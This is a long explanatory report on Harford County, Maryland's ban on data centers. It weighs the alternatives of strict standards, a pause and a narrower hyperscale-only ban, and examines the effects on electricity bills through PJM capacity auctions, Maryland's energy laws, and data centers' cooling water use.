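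## The alternatives put to the council: strict standards, a pause, a narrower ban

The council heard three alternatives to a blanket ban. Bill Vasilakopoulos, the owner of Mountain Branch, wanted the county to write strict standards and allow any data center that met them. Bennett and Robert wanted a pause while the county worked out what to do. Jimmy Paquette and State Senator J.B. Jennings wanted to ban hyperscale data centers but not smaller facilities. None of these plans would have let a developer start building that summer, because data centers would have stayed prohibited until the council changed the zoning code.

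### What the owner of Mountain Branch proposed

Bansil describes the proposal as a "hyperscale data center campus" on the golf course. One hyperscale building usually draws at least 100 megawatts, so a campus could draw several hundred. On May 19, Vasilakopoulos showed the council a website with the plans, but press accounts of the two hearings do not give the acreage, floor area, power draw or developer's name. Residents identified the developer as CloudHQ, but this remained unconfirmed.

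A formal application would have settled these points. The county had received none, which its spokesperson told WCBM was because the code did not allow data centers, so the council ruled out the project without a formal site plan to examine.

In remarks that WCBM quoted, Vasilakopoulos promised that the project would generate its own power, use neither public water nor the aquifer, and be able to send new power to the grid. His family stood to gain from the project, but he said it would benefit the county "and not just me and my family." No outside engineer or agency is known to have checked any of these claims.

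The power promise addresses the county's main objection, that it lacked the electricity for hyperscale centers. But Vasilakopoulos did not name a fuel in those remarks. A campus that runs day and night needs a power plant that does too, and supplying 100 megawatts around the clock with solar panels would take thousands of acres. The most likely fuel is natural gas, which would bring exhaust and noise to the site. The connection that would let the plant send power to the grid could also let the campus draw power from the grid when the plant breaks down. The county would have needed to know how much power the campus could draw and how often.

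The developer could have kept its water promise by cooling the buildings with air, filling a sealed loop once and recirculating the water, or bringing in water from another source, such as treated wastewater. Air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporating water, so that option would have required a somewhat larger power plant.

The community benefits agreement that the golf course's general manager presented could have been worth a lot, but such a contract binds only the parties who sign it. The golf course could not promise how a data center company would hire or what it would pay, so the agreement would have needed the developer's signature and terms binding any later buyer of the campus.

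### The argument for strict standards

Vasilakopoulos told the council that setting standards instead of passing a moratorium or a ban was "the difference between panic and policy," WMAR reported. His proposal's main strength was that the county would not have had to trust his promises. It could have made each one a condition, such as a limit on grid power, a prohibition on using wells or public water, and a noise limit at the property line. The developer could have built only if it met these conditions, and a campus that met them would cause few of the harms that most speakers complained about.

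Supporters of this approach could also cite action by the state legislature. Tom Sadowski heads the Maryland Economic Development Corporation, a public body that promotes and finances development. In April he said the legislature's action that session would make any data center provide its own power and avoid "a net negative impact on ratepayers," according to WCBM. If he was right, the state had already dealt with part of the problem, and the county could have concentrated on water, noise and location.

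In his June letter, Vasilakopoulos connected this argument to the county's unpublished studies. He called a permanent emergency ban without those studies "avoidance of the very factual review the public deserves," according to WCBM. Drafting standards would probably have produced that review. To limit grid power, for example, the county would have had to explain how much power it had, and the developer would have had to show how much it needed. Instead, the council had to choose between its own unpublished research finding and untested engineering promises.

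Standards are harder to enforce once a campus is running. The county can refuse a permit before construction, but afterward it can issue fines, which a company with billions of dollars invested might pay without changing anything, or try to shut down a site that many customers depend on. An ordinance could help by requiring independent measurements and by approving one building at a time, with each approval depending on how the previous building performed.

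### The unions and the Maryland Tech Council

Ryan Ambrose of UA Local 486, the plumbers' and steamfitters' union, agreed that residents' concerns were "fair" and asked for "smart planning and responsible oversight" instead of a permanent ban. Data centers need a lot of piping for cooling, so his members had a direct interest in the project.

His warning that the jobs would go elsewhere is plausible, but it partly undercuts the case for building in Harford. Construction workers travel to their jobs, so if a developer built the same campus in a neighboring county, many of the same plumbers could work on it, though those who live in Harford would drive farther. The county would lose more than the workers would, because it cannot collect property tax on a building in another county.

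At the June hearing, a resident whom WCBM did not name gave the usual reply that construction jobs are temporary and that the contractors would probably not all be local. Nearly all construction work is temporary, and tradespeople make their living by moving from one job to the next. The concern about local hiring is a better objection, but a community benefits agreement could have answered it by requiring contractors to hire a set share of their workers locally.

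The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, also wanted regulation, though perhaps less of it. Its chief executive, Kelly Schulz, had answered the county council's questions on April 14 and spoke of finding a way for "co-existence between an industry and a community," WMAR reported. WMAR's *Harford County Council unanimously votes to ban data centers* reported that, after the vote, the association said the ban "forecloses a generational economic opportunity" when the county could have regulated the industry on its own reasonable terms. The association also said the council had ignored facts showing that many concerns were "misunderstood or vastly overstated." The published parts of the statement do not specify which concerns.

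It is unclear what terms the association would have considered reasonable. Discussing regulation elsewhere in Maryland, Schulz told The BayNet, "I don't understand overregulating to limit the growth of a certain sector." A rule requiring every data center to build its own power plant might well count as overregulation by that test. In an August statement to Nachman about counties' responses to data centers, most of which were temporary pauses, the association used much of the same language and warned against "rushing to enact broad policies." Vasilakopoulos had offered to accept strict standards, but council members could not assume that the rest of the industry would accept them.

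### The argument for a pause

Bennett was considering a pause before the residents' campaign began. WMAR reported on April 9 that he had posted in March about drafting a 180-day moratorium. He believed data centers carried "tremendous risks of harm." In a social media post that WCBM quoted, he described the moratorium as "a blanket prohibition on their approval" until the county had learned more and put protections in place.

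Howard County's summary of his bill lists three reasons for it: multiple proposals for data centers, concern about their energy and water use, and the lack of specific zoning rules. The first seems to conflict with the Harford spokesperson's statement that the county had received no formal proposals. The summary probably includes informal approaches, such as the developer's visit to Robert's office.

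Some residents mainly wanted more time. Colin Deleyer told WMAR that there had not been enough time "to flesh out what the longterm or short term effects are." Chuck Huber, who disliked the sprawl and the energy use, wanted to slow things down until people understood the consequences.

Robert had the clearest idea of who should do the work. She wanted a team of community leaders, residents and department heads to examine the county and make sure it stayed "environmentally safe." In her reply on the petition page, *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD*, she concluded that Mountain Branch was the wrong place for a data center and that data centers were not "currently" in the community's interest, but she also noted that the county had no regulations for them.

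Her plan would have given residents a formal role in the research, which Cassilly's administration had done internally. People are more likely to accept a finding about electricity or noise if some of their neighbors helped check it. But the plan needed more expertise. Robert's list included no outside specialists, and it takes an engineer to judge whether a campus can run without public water or wells. Howard County's 11-member task force must include people who know utilities, water, acoustics and data center operations, as well as two representatives of building trades unions, The Banner reported.

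A pause would also have let the county use a state study of data centers' effects, which was due to the governor and the legislature by September 1, according to Nachman. If the moratorium had begun on May 19, the 90-day version would have expired two weeks before the study was due. The 180-day version would have lasted until November 15, leaving almost eleven weeks to read the study and draft a law. The November 3 election for council and executive would also have taken place before the longer moratorium ended, so voters could have asked each candidate what the county should do about data centers.

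A pause would have done little harm, because no application was pending. Tom Ballentine of NAIOP Maryland, a commercial real estate association, warned Howard County that a blanket moratorium sends "a negative market signal" that may be hard to reverse. But a permanent ban sends a stronger one, so his warning is not a reason to prefer Harford's ban to a pause.

A moratorium has a deadline, and a council that lets it expire without acting has to answer to residents on both sides. The council could also have ordered a study after passing the ban, but nobody would have had much reason to finish it once the ban was permanent. Cassilly would have considered that an advantage, because he thought the county already knew enough. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on how good the county's unpublished research was.

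Vasilakopoulos opposed the moratorium as well as the ban, although Bennett's original plan might have produced the standards he was asking for. Data centers would have stayed prohibited while the standards were being written, with or without a moratorium. The practical difference was that Bennett's study could have ended in a recommendation to ban them, while Vasilakopoulos wanted the council to commit to allowing them under conditions.

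### The argument for a narrower ban

Jennings feared that the bill's wording would shut down harmless facilities. Paquette cited the Verizon site on Carsins Run Road as an example, saying it had not been a problem. "Not every data center is the enemy," he told the council. He considered hyperscale AI data centers the enemy and objected that the bill treated a 500-megawatt AI campus like a small telephone switching station.

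This is a strong argument because supporters of the ban would not have had to give up anything they were campaigning for. Their complaints about power, water and industrial scale hardly apply to a building that routes telephone calls. A ban limited to large facilities would also have stopped the Mountain Branch project, and it would have given the planning director a clear rule for small ones. Paquette also thought a precise law would be easier to defend in court.

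Montgomery County took a similar approach, adopting a zoning amendment that defines hyperscale facilities and temporarily prohibits new ones, according to *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development* (Modrich, 2026).

### Paquette's draft

The amendment Paquette submitted at the June 9 hearing would allow one kind of new facility, which he calls a "low-scale telecommunications facility." It could only route, switch and transmit commercial telecommunications traffic, and could go in any district that allows industrial or commercial uses. The amendment would prohibit all other data centers and "data processing" uses everywhere, explicitly including AI training, running AI models for users, cloud computing campuses and cryptocurrency mining.

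A new facility would need at least 100 contiguous acres under one owner. Its buildings could cover no more than 125,000 square feet or three percent of the land, whichever was less, and would have to stand at least 500 feet from the property line. The owner would have to protect the rest of the land permanently with a conservation easement, a legal restriction on development that binds future owners. On a 100-acre parcel, that would preserve about 97 acres.

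The facility could draw no more than 5 megawatts, averaged over 30 days, and could not use water for cooling. The county would inspect it every year and charge between $5,000 and $8,750 for the visit. Inspectors would check its equipment, its state environmental permits and two efficiency ratios:

- Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. At the draft's limit of 1.4, cooling and other overhead could use at most 0.4 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reached the computers.
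- Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the water consumed for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. The draft's limit is half a liter.

The draft also includes rules to prevent evasion. An owner could not split a project into phases to get around the size limit, and a buyer would inherit every obligation. The electric utility would report the facility's power use directly to the county, so inspectors would not have to rely on the operator's figures. The county could not grant a variance from the main limits. These rules would have been useful in any set of strict standards, including the kind Vasilakopoulos said he wanted.

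### Does the model site meet the draft's own rules?

Paquette based the draft on the Carsins Run Road site because limits look less arbitrary when they come from a real facility with an operating record. The approach is sensible, but the site would fail some of the rules he derived from it.

| Draft rule | Carsins Run Road, by Paquette's account |
|---|---|
| At least 100 acres | 34.5 acres |
| Buildings on at most 3% of the land | About 114,000 square feet of buildings and other improvements, equal to 7.6% of the land |
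| At most 125,000 square feet of buildings | Within the limit |
| At most 5 megawatts | "At least 1.8" in one place, below 5 in another |
| No water-based cooling | A 3,000-ton chilled-water plant in one place, air units only in another |
| PUE of at most 1.4 | No figure given |

Paquette knows about the acreage problem and says the county would exempt existing facilities. His proposed ordinance contains no such exemption, so the site would have to rely on the county's ordinary protection for non-conforming uses.

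The cooling problem is more serious. A chilled-water plant pumps cold water through a building to carry away heat. Some plants then release the heat by evaporating water outdoors, while others use fans and consume almost no water. If the site has a chilled-water plant, Paquette's claim that its water use is "functionally zero" could still be true, but his claim that it has no water-based cooling would be false. The draft requires new facilities to be "functionally equivalent" to this site or more restrictive, so an applicant and the county could argue about which description was correct.

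The page also makes the site's record with its neighbors look better than it is. Paquette lists no community complaints on record, but elsewhere he describes the neighbor's complaints at the 2022 hearing, which the examiner found largely unsubstantiated.

### Would the limits exclude the right buildings?

Paquette's claim that any hyperscale AI facility would exceed a PUE of 1.4 is probably wrong. Companies that run very large data centers save a lot of money by reducing overhead, and many of their buildings have a PUE well below 1.4. Google has reported an average of about 1.1 for its large data centers. An old telephone building with ordinary air conditioners is more likely to exceed the limit, especially because the draft would not let it use water to save electricity. The limit could therefore exclude the small facilities Paquette wants to allow and do little to stop the large ones.

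The water limit has a similar weakness, because the ratio alone would not force a facility to cool with air. A facility drawing 5 megawatts with a PUE of 1.4 could consume about 11,000 gallons a day and still comply. Paquette prefers the limit to a ban on particular cooling equipment because he thinks courts would accept it more readily, but his draft also bans water-based cooling equipment.

The size rules also do little to separate large data centers from small ones. The three percent rule has no effect, because three percent of the smallest permitted parcel, 100 acres, is 130,680 square feet, which already exceeds the fixed cap of 125,000. A typical hyperscale building fits within that cap. The 100-acre minimum would mostly affect small projects, since a telephone company that needed a modest switching station would have to buy at least 100 acres for it.

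The 5-megawatt power limit is the most useful of the numbers, because a hyperscale center needs far more. But the draft's development standards measure power at the "utility interconnect," where the site joins the grid. A campus with its own power plant, like the one Vasilakopoulos was promising, might draw almost nothing there. The draft would still prohibit such a campus for running AI or cloud services, but the county would have to prove what the computers were doing, and the utility's monthly reports would not help much.

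The definitions are too broad in other ways. They cover "any facility, structure, or operation" that draws more than 5 megawatts, runs AI models, or uses water-based cooling. Read literally, they would prohibit a large factory, or a hospital that cools its wards with chilled water, as a data center use. A court would probably not read the law that way, but Paquette wrote the draft so that judges would not have to guess what "data center" means. The draft also does not address Jennings's concern about ordinary server rooms, because they process data and are not telecommunications facilities.

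A much shorter amendment could have fixed most of these problems. The council could have defined a data center as a site whose main use is storing, processing or transmitting data for users elsewhere, and banned those that need more than 5 megawatts from all sources combined. The main-use test would exempt hospitals and colleges, and counting all sources would cover a data center campus with its own power plant. Before choosing the limit, the county would need a measurement of the power demand at the Carsins Run Road site. That site would fall well under 5 megawatts if it needs 1.8 megawatts, but not if it needs its whole 3,000-ton cooling plant.

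## Electricity supply and household bills

At the June hearing, county official Steven Overbay compared the power use of one hyperscale data center to that of more than 100,000 homes, about as many as Harford has. In remarks quoted by CBS News, he added that one facility "could double the county's residential electricity demand" and send bills "even higher."

His arithmetic about size is sound. It is harder to tell whether a data center in Harford would raise bills there, because the county gets its electricity from a market that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois.

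### One data center and 100,000 homes

A common round figure for an American home's electricity use is 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. At that rate, 100,000 homes use 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 137 megawatts.

Maryland homes may use a little less electricity. In a July presentation to a civic group, David Lapp, head of the state agency that represents residential utility customers, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, illustrated electric bills with a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month (Lapp, 2026). That figure is only a rough guide for Harford, because his example was a Pepco customer in the Washington suburbs and most of Harford buys from Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE). At that rate, 100,000 homes would use an average of 123 megawatts, and Harford's 101,795 households would use 126.

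A steady 100 megawatts supplies 73,000 to 81,000 homes if each uses 900 to 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The Baltimore Banner's range of 40,000 to 90,000 homes makes Overbay's figure seem high. But the low end of that range implies that each home uses 1,825 kilowatt-hours a month, about twice Lapp's figure, and probably reflects demand on very hot or cold days rather than the yearly average.

Data centers rarely draw their maximum power all year. One that averaged 80 percent of its maximum would need a connection of about 155 to 170 megawatts to use as much electricity as 100,000 homes. A large hyperscale building or a small campus would need a connection of that size, so Overbay's claim is reasonable for the kind of project the county feared.

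His comparison overstates the strain on the grid at the summer peak. A data center's demand is nearly constant, while homes use far more than their average on hot summer evenings, and the grid has to be large enough for those evenings. A data center that uses as much energy in a year as 100,000 homes therefore adds less to the peak than 100,000 new homes would.

Cassilly's finding that the county lacked the power for hyperscale centers could mean that Harford's power lines and substations are too small, which BGE could establish with an engineering study. It could also mean that there are too few power plants, but that shortage is regional, because the county has no separate supply of electricity. According to GridInfo's *Summary of Electricity Activity in Harford County, MD*, plants in the county generate about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, enough for more than 160,000 homes at Lapp's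 rate. That power goes into the regional grid, which also supplies Harford's homes.

### The capacity auction

Lapp says data centers can raise three parts of a household bill: energy, transmission and capacity. The energy charge pays for the electricity itself, and the transmission charge pays for the high-voltage lines that carry it. The capacity charge pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, whether or not they run.

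PJM, which operates the grid and the wholesale market, buys capacity in auctions, normally about three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant gets the same price per megawatt, except where congested power lines cause local differences. Utilities and other suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

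Because everyone pays the same price, a small amount of new demand can cost existing customers a lot. Suppose the owners of 100 megawatts of old plants will accept $30 per megawatt per day, and the owner of the next plant wants $300. Customers who need 100 megawatts pay $3,000 a day. If a newcomer needs five megawatts more, the price rises to $300 for everybody. The newcomer pays $1,500 a day, and the original customers pay $30,000 for the same capacity.

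The numbers in that example are invented, but the real market is also very sensitive to small changes in supply. According to an analysis described in the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *FERC and PJM Issues*, the absence of two Baltimore-area power plants from the 2024 auction cost customers across the region more than $5 billion. The plants amounted to less than 1.5 percent of the capacity PJM bought.

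Capacity in most of the region cost $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, and $269.92 for the following year. In the latest auction, held in July 2026 for the year beginning in June 2028, the price was $325, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). That was the maximum under a price cap that grew out of an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor. PJM estimates that without the cap the price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $13.3 billion higher.

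Even at $325, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its target. It expects to have 14.7 percent more capacity than peak demand, instead of the 20 percent it wants. PJM says this means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

At $325, each kilowatt that a household adds to peak demand costs about $9.90 a month, compared with about 90 cents at $28.92. Lapp estimates that, before temporary credits, the first two high-priced auctions together added $16.49 a month to a BGE household's bill, or almost $200 a year. For Delmarva Power, which serves a smaller part of Harford, the figure is $10.43 a month. The two auctions since then ended at nearly the same price, so they should keep the increase in place without adding much to it.

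### How much of the increase comes from data centers

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect of data centers by calculating what an auction would have cost without them. It removes the data centers already running and those PJM expects from the demand forecast, then compares the resulting cost with the actual one. Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that including data centers raised the cost of the auction for 2026/27 by $7.3 billion, which is 82 percent of the cost without them and 45 percent of the actual cost.

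| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Monitor's estimate for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Data centers account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in PJM capacity costs over the four auctions, or 46 percent, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Their share has fallen from 63 to 38 percent because the price cap limits the actual cost while the estimated cost without data centers has kept rising, which narrows the gap between the two. The decline therefore does not show that data centers are becoming less of a burden.

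Many of these data centers do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported in January that unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the cost of the previous month's auction. Developers often apply for power in several places for a single project, so forecasts can count it more than once. In November, the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

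Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, argue instead that the main causes are the design of PJM's auction and the way PJM models supply and demand. They rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimated that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The estimate is hard to check because their firm, SemiAnalysis, which sells its energy research, reserves the full model for clients. But PJM has conceded part of their argument. In a May report cited in the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM called the current market design incompatible with securing enough supply, partly because it guarantees a price for only one year.

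These explanations are compatible. Data centers would have raised prices much less if supply had been plentiful, and PJM's mistakes would have cost customers less if there had been few data centers. Estimates of the separate causes can therefore add up to more than the whole increase. The total cost of the auction covering 2025/26 rose by about $12.5 billion. In one of the monitor's scenarios, data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of that, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Customers to see higher electric bills this fall*. The same office blamed flaws in the auction for more than $7.6 billion in excess charges, according to Inside Climate News' *Consumer Watchdog Accuses Regional Grid Operator of Overcharging Marylanders for Power*, which brings the sum of the two estimates to about $16.9 billion. The monitor's figure is best read as what customers would have saved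 without data centers if nothing else had changed.

Cassilly blames Maryland's green energy policies, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, calls the state's energy rules "the real problem." State policy can affect which plants stay open, but it cannot be the main reason for the latest auction price, which was the same in Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

The monitor estimates that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price of power through the capacity market from January to July 2026, or 9 percent of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 a month of that if its supplier passed the cost on evenly. The estimate leaves out any effect on energy prices and transmission.

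### Power lines and local equipment

PJM also decides which large transmission lines the region needs and who pays for them. It divides half the cost of the highest-voltage lines among utility areas by their share of total demand, and the other half by where it expects each line's power to go. Many of the new lines serve Northern Virginia, which borders Maryland and has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

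In May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel filed a complaint about these rules with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM. Over three years PJM had approved $22 billion of projects, mostly to meet demand from data centers, and assigned $2 billion of the cost to Maryland. The office's *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules* estimates that this will add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years, or about $345 for the average residential customer, just under $3 a month. Lapp's figures show that about two-thirds of Maryland's share comes from the half of the formula based on the flow of power, so the state is paying largely for its location. The complaint was still pending in August.

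A data center may also need a new substation or stronger lines nearby. If the utility builds them and the data center closes early or never opens, other customers can end up paying for them. Local costs are hard to predict. BGE's transmission projects on the Baltimore Peninsula, a waterfront development, went from an estimated $105 million to $407 million, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel.

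A large customer can also lower other people's bills by helping to pay for equipment the utility already has. Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council cited research by the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics finding that a 100-megawatt data center produces more than $3 million in surplus value that could reduce other customers' costs. If that is an annual figure, it comes to little more than a dollar a year for each of Maryland's roughly 2.4 million residential customers. The benefit would have to be much larger to offset the capacity costs.

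The Daily Record's *Maryland's new energy law intertwines with data center boom* (2026) also quoted Owen Rouse, a commercial real estate executive, who asked why Virginians pay about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and Marylanders 20 cents when Virginia has over ten times as many data centers. The prices differ partly because Virginia's largest utility owns power plants and recovers their costs through regulated rates, while Maryland's utilities buy power on the market. Maryland also pays part of the cost of Virginia's new transmission lines. Virginia shows that a state can have many data centers and fairly cheap power, but the comparison doesn't establish that data centers keep prices low.

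### What a ban in one county can change

Harford's ban has very little effect on the regional price of capacity. A 137-megawatt data center would account for about 0.1 percent of the capacity PJM bought in July. If its developer builds in Pennsylvania or Virginia instead, PJM needs just as much capacity, and Harford's households pay the same price. PJM expects demand from data centers to grow by as much as 70,000 megawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*), and hardly any of that growth would have been in Harford even without the ban.

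One more data center would not have changed the price in the July auction, because the price was already at the cap. It would only have made the shortage worse. Without a cap, the extra demand would have raised the price a little for everyone from New Jersey to Illinois.

The ban keeps bills down through the regional market only if it prevents a data center from being built anywhere in PJM's territory, not just in Harford. That could happen if many counties adopted similar bans, but Harford cannot make them do so, and residents of counties with bans save no more than residents of counties without them.

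Location matters more for some costs. The lines into the Baltimore area can carry a limited amount of power, so when PJM runs short of capacity that it can deliver there, the local price rises above the regional one. This happened in the auction for 2025/26, when BGE's area paid $466.35 per megawatt-day and most of the region paid $269.92. Under those conditions, a data center in Harford would have raised the price mainly for BGE's customers. The Baltimore area has paid the regional price in every auction since, but it still depends heavily on imports, and its power plants supplied only about 2,300 megawatts in the July auction.

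PJM also plans a one-time purchase of extra capacity, called a backstop, on contracts of up to 15 years. PJM would charge more to areas where utilities expect data centers to grow. In an August filing, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) estimated that the backstop could cost residential customers of Potomac Edison, which serves much of western Maryland, as much as $483.2 million over 15 years. The maximum for BGE's residential customers was $79.6 million, although BGE is several times larger. Frederick County, which has about half of the state's data centers, is in Potomac Edison's area. The difference suggests that keeping data centers out of a utility's area can save its customers a substantial amount.

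In a complaint to FERC, the People's Counsel asks that the cost of transmission lines for data centers be charged to the areas where the data centers are, or to the data centers themselves. If FERC agreed to the first option, Maryland customers would pay less for lines that serve data centers in Virginia, but BGE's customers would bear more of the cost of any lines needed for a new campus in Harford.

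Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) serves Baltimore and most of its suburbs as well as Harford, so Harford's residents would share the cost of serving a data center in Baltimore County, and Baltimore County's residents benefit from Harford's ban. The county line matters most for local equipment. If no large data center comes to Harford, BGE does not have to build a substation there to serve it, and nobody has to pay for that substation if the project fails.

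### Maryland's energy laws of 2025 and 2026

Maryland has tried to address the same costs by changing what data centers pay. The Next Generation Energy Act, signed in May 2025, required a separate rate for customers that need at least 100 megawatts of electricity and use, on average, at least 80 percent of their maximum. The state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, was to write the rules.

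The commission's staff proposed rules on who pays for studies of a new connection, what a customer owes if it cancels, and what collateral it must provide. Without collateral, the utility may be unable to collect what it is owed by a company that has abandoned a project. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) concluded that special rates of this kind are the strongest legal tool now available to protect customers from the cost of failed projects.

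In 2026 the legislature passed the Utility RELIEF Act, which lowered the thresholds to 25 megawatts and 60 percent, so almost any hyperscale data center would now qualify. The act also requires utilities to pass on to data centers any costs that PJM assigns to them through the capacity auctions, according to *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*, a guide by DeMarco, who supports many of the act's energy provisions. New large customers must join a state registry and disclose whether they have applied for power elsewhere in the region for the same project, which should make demand forecasts more accurate.

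These laws could protect Harford's households fairly well from the cost of local equipment once the rules are in place. In August the commission was still working on the rules, and the People's Counsel had said that the staff's proposals needed tightening. The council voted in June without knowing how strong the final protections would be.

The laws are less effective against higher capacity prices. In the example with the $300 power plant, charging the newcomer for its own five megawatts recovers $1,500 a day, but the original customers still pay $27,000 more than before. Lapp says the RELIEF Act also directs the commission to identify indirect capacity and transmission costs and charge them to the data center that caused them. In principle, that could include some of the $27,000. But the commission would have to estimate how much one data center had raised a price set across 13 states,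 and the data center would surely dispute the estimate.

Maryland also cannot regulate data centers in Virginia. Rhyan Lake, a spokesperson for Governor Wes Moore, told The Daily Record that no state can control the wholesale cost of energy. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, thinks the solution has to come from PJM. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, and PJM to hold a separate auction for those that cannot. Data centers would then no longer drive up the price other customers pay. Google, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March to protect consumers from these costs, but Bowring told Utility Dive that they cannot keep the promise under PJM's current rules.

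The RELIEF Act offers data centers incentives to supply their own power but does not require them to, although Tom Sadowski of the Maryland Economic Development Corporation had said in April that the legislature's action would. A data center that adds clean capacity equal to 80 percent of its peak demand gets priority for a grid connection, and one that reaches 100 percent gets further benefits. Batteries and agreements to cut demand count toward the total, but gas plants do not.

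### A campus with its own power plant

Bill Vasilakopoulos, the golf course's owner, promised that the Mountain Branch project would generate all its own power. If it did, most of the county's argument about electricity would be answered. The monitor has recommended the same approach for the whole region. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor found that requiring new data centers to bring new generation would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain data center forecasts on other customers.

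The power plant would have to be new, because a data center that buys the output of an existing plant leaves less for other customers, and PJM then has to replace it. The Banner reported that TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company, has federal approval to buy the Morgantown power plant in Charles County for a planned data center complex. Other customers would lose any power the complex takes from the plant's existing generators.

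The plant would also have to be larger than the data center's average demand. PJM counts only part of a power plant's full output as reliable capacity, because plants break down and run short of fuel. In the July auction, it credited its reference plant with about 79 percent of its full output. At that rate, a steady 137-megawatt load needs about 173 megawatts of generation, plus a reserve. A campus with no grid connection would need still more, because it could not draw power from the grid while a generator was under repair.

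A project of that size would be significant for PJM. In the July auction, new power plants supplied only 317 megawatts across the region. If the campus sold surplus power during a shortage, it would help other customers, as Vasilakopoulos suggested. But the small total also shows how hard it is to build plants now. PJM blames its shortfall partly on supply chain problems, and a developer in Joppa would have to buy generators in the same market.

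Delays matter because a data center usually takes less time to build than a power plant. A developer whose buildings were ready first would have a strong reason to ask for grid power until the plant opened, and each year of drawing on the grid would add to the regional shortage. The county could have prevented this by refusing to let the buildings open before the plant did.

PJM would still have to keep capacity ready for the campus if it relied on the grid whenever its own plant failed, which might happen on the hottest day of the year. The campus could avoid this by agreeing to let the utility cut it off when power is short. The RELIEF Act requires the Public Service Commission to create a voluntary service of this kind. With a new plant and that agreement, the campus would have little effect on Harford's electric bills, though its neighbors would be exposed to the plant's exhaust and noise.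 Vasilakopoulos's published remarks do not mention such an agreement.

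## Water, noise and air

A data center's water use, noise and exhaust affect its neighbors whatever its power source, but Harford's residents had little local evidence about any of these. Maryland's largest data center development is Quantum Frederick, on the old aluminum smelter site in Frederick County. None of its data centers was operating as of June 2026, according to *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD* by Nature Forward, an environmental group that campaigns for tighter rules on the industry. Most of the useful numbers come from Virginia, from permit applications and from basic physics.

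### How cooling uses water

A data center has to move its heat outdoors. An evaporative cooling system does this by evaporating water, which removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat per gallon. A 100-megawatt data center that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 940,000 gallons a day. It would need somewhat more than that, because operators regularly drain and replace water in which minerals have built up.

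An air-cooled data center uses fans, with mechanical chillers for hot weather. It needs almost no water but more electricity.

A closed-loop system circulates the same water between the computers and equipment outside, and the sealed loop seldom needs refilling. The outdoor equipment releases the heat either with fans or by evaporating other water, so a "closed-loop" data center may use a lot of water or hardly any. The Maryland Tech Council describes closed loops as systems that "recycle wastewater," which confuses them with a different measure, using treated wastewater instead of drinking water.

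Many operators combine these methods. Amazon's *IAD534 Data Center Project Overview* (2026), a presentation on a planned four-building campus in Frederick County, describes cooling with outside air for about 96 percent of the year and evaporating water only in the hottest periods, which leaves at most 350 hours a year of water cooling. Amazon says using water cuts the power it needs on the hottest days by 25 to 35 percent. If so, a campus that draws 100 megawatts with water would need 133 to 154 megawatts without it, at the time of year when the grid has the least spare capacity.

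These are the company's own figures, and the documents are not always consistent. A slide puts the industry's average power usage effectiveness at 1.58, while a handout from the same meeting puts it at 1.25.

Amazon also reports using five ounces of water per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of the limit in Jimmy Paquette's draft ordinance. At that rate, computers drawing 100 megawatts would use about 94,000 gallons a day on average, but they would use most of it in short bursts. On a hot afternoon, a 100-megawatt campus relying entirely on evaporation would use about 39,000 gallons an hour, when farms and gardens also need water. To protect its supply, a county would have to limit peak daily use as well as annual use.

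### Water use at real sites, and at golf courses

A study for Baltimore County found that a data center in Northern Virginia used about 18,000 gallons of water a day, compared with 82 for a single-family home in the county, according to The Banner's *What to know about data centers in Maryland* (2026). That is about as much as 220 homes use. The comparison slightly understates the data center's effect on the local water supply, because most of the water a household uses indoors drains to a treatment plant, while evaporated water is lost to the local supply.

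Evaporating 18,000 gallons of water a day removes only about two megawatts of heat, so the Virginia building must be small or get most of its cooling from air. Its water use is a poor guide to that of a hyperscale campus that relies on evaporation.

The Tech Council cites a Virginia legislative committee's finding that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. The committee also reported that data centers accounted for less than 0.5 percent of Virginia's water withdrawals in 2023. A large data center could still strain a small water system even if both findings are true.

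The industry often compares a data center's water use to a golf course's. The comparison is relevant in Joppa, where the campus would replace a golf course, but the Tech Council does not give a figure in gallons for either.

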